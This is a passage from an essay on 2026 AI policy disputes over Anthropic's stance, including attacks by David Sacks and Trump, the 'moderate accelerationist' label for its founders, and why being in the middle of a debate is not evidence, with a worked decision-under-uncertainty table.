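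Sacks had a simpler response to the September essay: "go ahead". If what Amodei and Altman saw in their own laboratories frightened them, he supported their decision to slow down, but they should "stop pretending" they needed anyone's permission. He suspected that they feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. According to the Indian Express, he also thought that demanding a favourite set of rules in exchange for not building superintelligence would look like blackmail. Bolt (2026) made the same argument to conservative readers in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*.

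The next day Sacks told CBS News that Amodei should explain how Anthropic could make AI safe or "step aside and let someone else lead it", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he said. Halt advocates tell Anthropic much the same thing. But Sacks also said that China would race ahead if America paused all development, so he wanted worried companies to stop and the rest to continue. That would leave the most dangerous work to the people least worried about it, and Amodei says he runs Anthropic to prevent that outcome.

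Accelerationists don't agree on what Anthropic hopes to gain. Sacks thinks regulation would entrench the leading companies. That is unlikely if the rules would also ruin them, as Trump implied by asking when an industry's leaders had ever requested rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, suggested that AI companies emphasised security problems because they planned to sell security products.

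### A defensive reason to reject a halt

Attacks like these give Anthropic a practical reason to keep its distance from halt advocates, whatever its leaders think of the advocates' arguments. Sacks accuses the company of frightening people to get its way. That accusation would be much easier to believe if Anthropic said it wanted AI development stopped, or if its chief executive appeared beside people who did.

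The government can also do the company serious harm. Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic's models a security risk and that one of its more advanced models had been under a temporary ban. Trump boasted that his administration had already stopped the company from "doing bad, or potentially bad" things. In the same post he described a conspiracy against AI and data centres, and warned traitors and leakers to beware. A chief executive who reads that has good reason to make clear that he is not asking for a halt.

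Under the defensive explanation, Anthropic needs only a few officials to decide that it is not an enemy, whereas the compromise effect would require many readers to judge the company more favourably because of the alternatives beside it. The defensive explanation is also consistent with Amodei being sincere, since he may reject a halt on principle and also find it useful to say so loudly.

The distance has given only partial protection. Sacks attacked mandatory testing almost as fiercely as he would a ban, and Trump dismissed the September essay even though it explicitly excluded halting. Hassett's praise suggests the distance may have helped with some officials. The Democrats' victory in November offers a test, because a company that rejected a halt mainly to survive in Washington should soften that rejection as the threat recedes. Amodei didn't soften his in his November essay, but Trump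 still controlled the Pentagon and the rest of the executive branch, so the threat had not receded very far.

### When both sides complain

People criticized from both sides sometimes treat the criticism as a sign of balance. Journalists defend their coverage this way, and a reader might defend Anthropic the same way, since Sacks thinks the company asks for too much and MIRI thinks it asks for far too little.

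Anyone who holds one of the seven positions other than the first or the last will hear complaints from both sides. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic wanted little more than disclosure laws, and Sacks accused it of fear-mongering while safety campaigners accused it of weakening reform. A year later it wanted an agency that could stop a training run. Brivael Le Pogam complained that Amodei had spent pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch, according to Freedom Bunker, and Häggström found the company's voluntary waiting period hopelessly short. The criticism stayed much the same while Anthropic's strictest demand moved three positions, so we can't use it to judge which of the two policies was balanced.

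One critic says a plan is too weak and another says it is self-serving, but a plan can easily be both. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, accepted neither of the usual accusations after the September essay. He thought Amodei was mostly honest but that the plan had important flaws.

Some critics' objections don't fit on a scale from speed to caution. Aidan Gomez, who compared coordinated pacing to a cartel, objected to who would make the rules. In November 2026, several rivals attacked Anthropic over how much authority people should hand to AI systems. Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d'Anthropic se défend de vouloir "céder le libre arbitre humain"* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept handing society over to AI. Sam Altman said that a cure for cancer would be a terrible selling point if it meant living like a pampered labrador.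 Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and complained that some AI bosses repeated slogans about human control without changing their products.

A person who agrees with Wang could want AI to advance as fast as possible or could want a ban. Wang's question is therefore separate from the question of how fast AI should advance. A developer can be moderate on one and extreme on the other, so "the middle" does not identify a single position.

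### Were Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists"?

Some critics put Anthropic on the accelerationist side because of what its founders did before starting the company. They call the founders "moderate accelerationists", meaning people who worried about safety but repeatedly chose to speed up AI.

At OpenAI, Amodei co-led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), some of his colleagues wanted to increase the size of the models gradually, but Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once. Doctoral students at the best universities then felt lucky to have ten. He argued that OpenAI should build larger models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that it would have time to make them safe while it was ahead.

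In January 2020, several of Anthropic's future founders also published a paper on "scaling laws", which show how a model's performance improves as developers increase its size, data and computing power. The critics consider the paper close to a recipe that rivals could follow. After OpenAI opened GPT-3 to customers that June, DeepMind put more resources into language models, and researchers at Meta asked their bosses to do the same.

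Amodei's circle answered that somebody else would soon have built such models anyway. That argument was weaker in 2019 than it is now. By Hao's account, Google invented the underlying technique, but its head of research couldn't persuade the company to invest heavily in language models until ChatGPT alarmed it, and Chinese investors waited for the same proof. It is much less certain how much time the world lost because of the founders. The critics guess at least a few years, but nobody can test that.

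Others dislike the label "accelerationist", even if they accept much of the history. The founders didn't talk or act like accelerationists in the usual sense, since they delayed releases and worried publicly about misuse. Adding "moderate" doesn't help much. One objector compared "moderate accelerationist" to "moderate communist", which could mean a Chinese leader who allows markets or an American democratic socialist. The phrase could likewise describe someone who thinks human extinction would be only fairly bad, someone who thinks faster AI does more good than harm, or someone half of whose actions happened to speed AI up. The critics reply that the label describes the founders' actions, whatever their intentions.

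On that reading, the claim can be at least partly checked. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up supports it, and so does the company's prospectus, which, according to Tahiti Infos, credits Claude with more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. But if developers are judged by their effects, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are accelerationists too, and the label doesn't distinguish Anthropic from its rivals. It would be clearer to say that Anthropic has sped up AI and debate how much.

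The argument adds a second way to place Anthropic, by its effect on the pace of AI as well as by the laws it asks for. By the end of 2026 it had moved well towards the halt advocates in the laws it asked for, but it was also one of the two or three companies doing most to bring powerful AI closer. Amodei concedes part of the latter point.

### Why the middle is not evidence

The belief that the truth must lie between two opposing views is a fallacy called the argument to moderation. If one doctor wants to remove an inflamed appendix and another wants to leave it alone, removing half of it is not a sensible compromise. If being in the middle were evidence that a policy is right, anyone could make a policy more likely to be right by persuading a few people to demand something more extreme.

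The fallacy is tempting because splitting the difference sometimes does work. Suppose two people estimate the same number, and their errors are *e₁* and *e₂*. The squared error of their average is

((e₁ + e₂) / 2)² = (e₁² + e₂²) / 2 − ((e₁ − e₂) / 2)²

When two estimates differ, the squared error of their average is smaller than the mean of their squared errors. If the true figure is 30 and the estimates are 10 and 60, the average is 35, much closer than either. But if the true figure is 5, the average is further off than the lower estimate. Averaging therefore makes sense for someone who has no idea which estimator to trust, but someone who knows that one has better evidence should lean towards that one's estimate.

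This applies to estimates, such as the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and not directly to policies. It also assumes that nobody chose the estimates to produce a particular average. A speaker who picks two opponents to stand between has done that, or at least could have.

Uncertainty can still justify a moderate policy, but how moderate depends on the cost of each mistake. Treat the invented figures for group A as one person's beliefs, so that this person gives a 30% chance that no special rules is the right policy, 25% to disclosure, and so on. Let each place on the ladder that turns out to be too lax cost *L*, and each place too strict cost *S*. The best choice is then the first position at which the chance that the right policy is no stricter reaches

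L / (L + S)

| Cost of too lax compared with too strict | Chance to reach | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 17% | No special rules |
| Equal | 50% | Disclosure |
| Five times | 83% | Limits on pace |
| Nine times | 90% | Temporary or conditional pause |

The beliefs are the same in every row. This person thinks it more likely than not that disclosure or less would be enough, but should still support limits on pace if rules that are too lax would do five times as much harm as rules that are too strict. Someone with the same beliefs who fears that strict rules would set medical progress back by decades could want no special rules at all.

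The calculation assumes that the steps are equal and that a policy halfway along has results halfway along, which isn't always true. A slowdown that binds only the careful developers could be worse than either a slowdown for everyone or none, because the careless ones would take the lead. Moderation is safest when governments can correct a mistake in either direction. An agency that sets its first limits too low can raise them the following year, if the law allows it and someone reviews them, but it can't undo a catastrophe that happened because the limits were too high.
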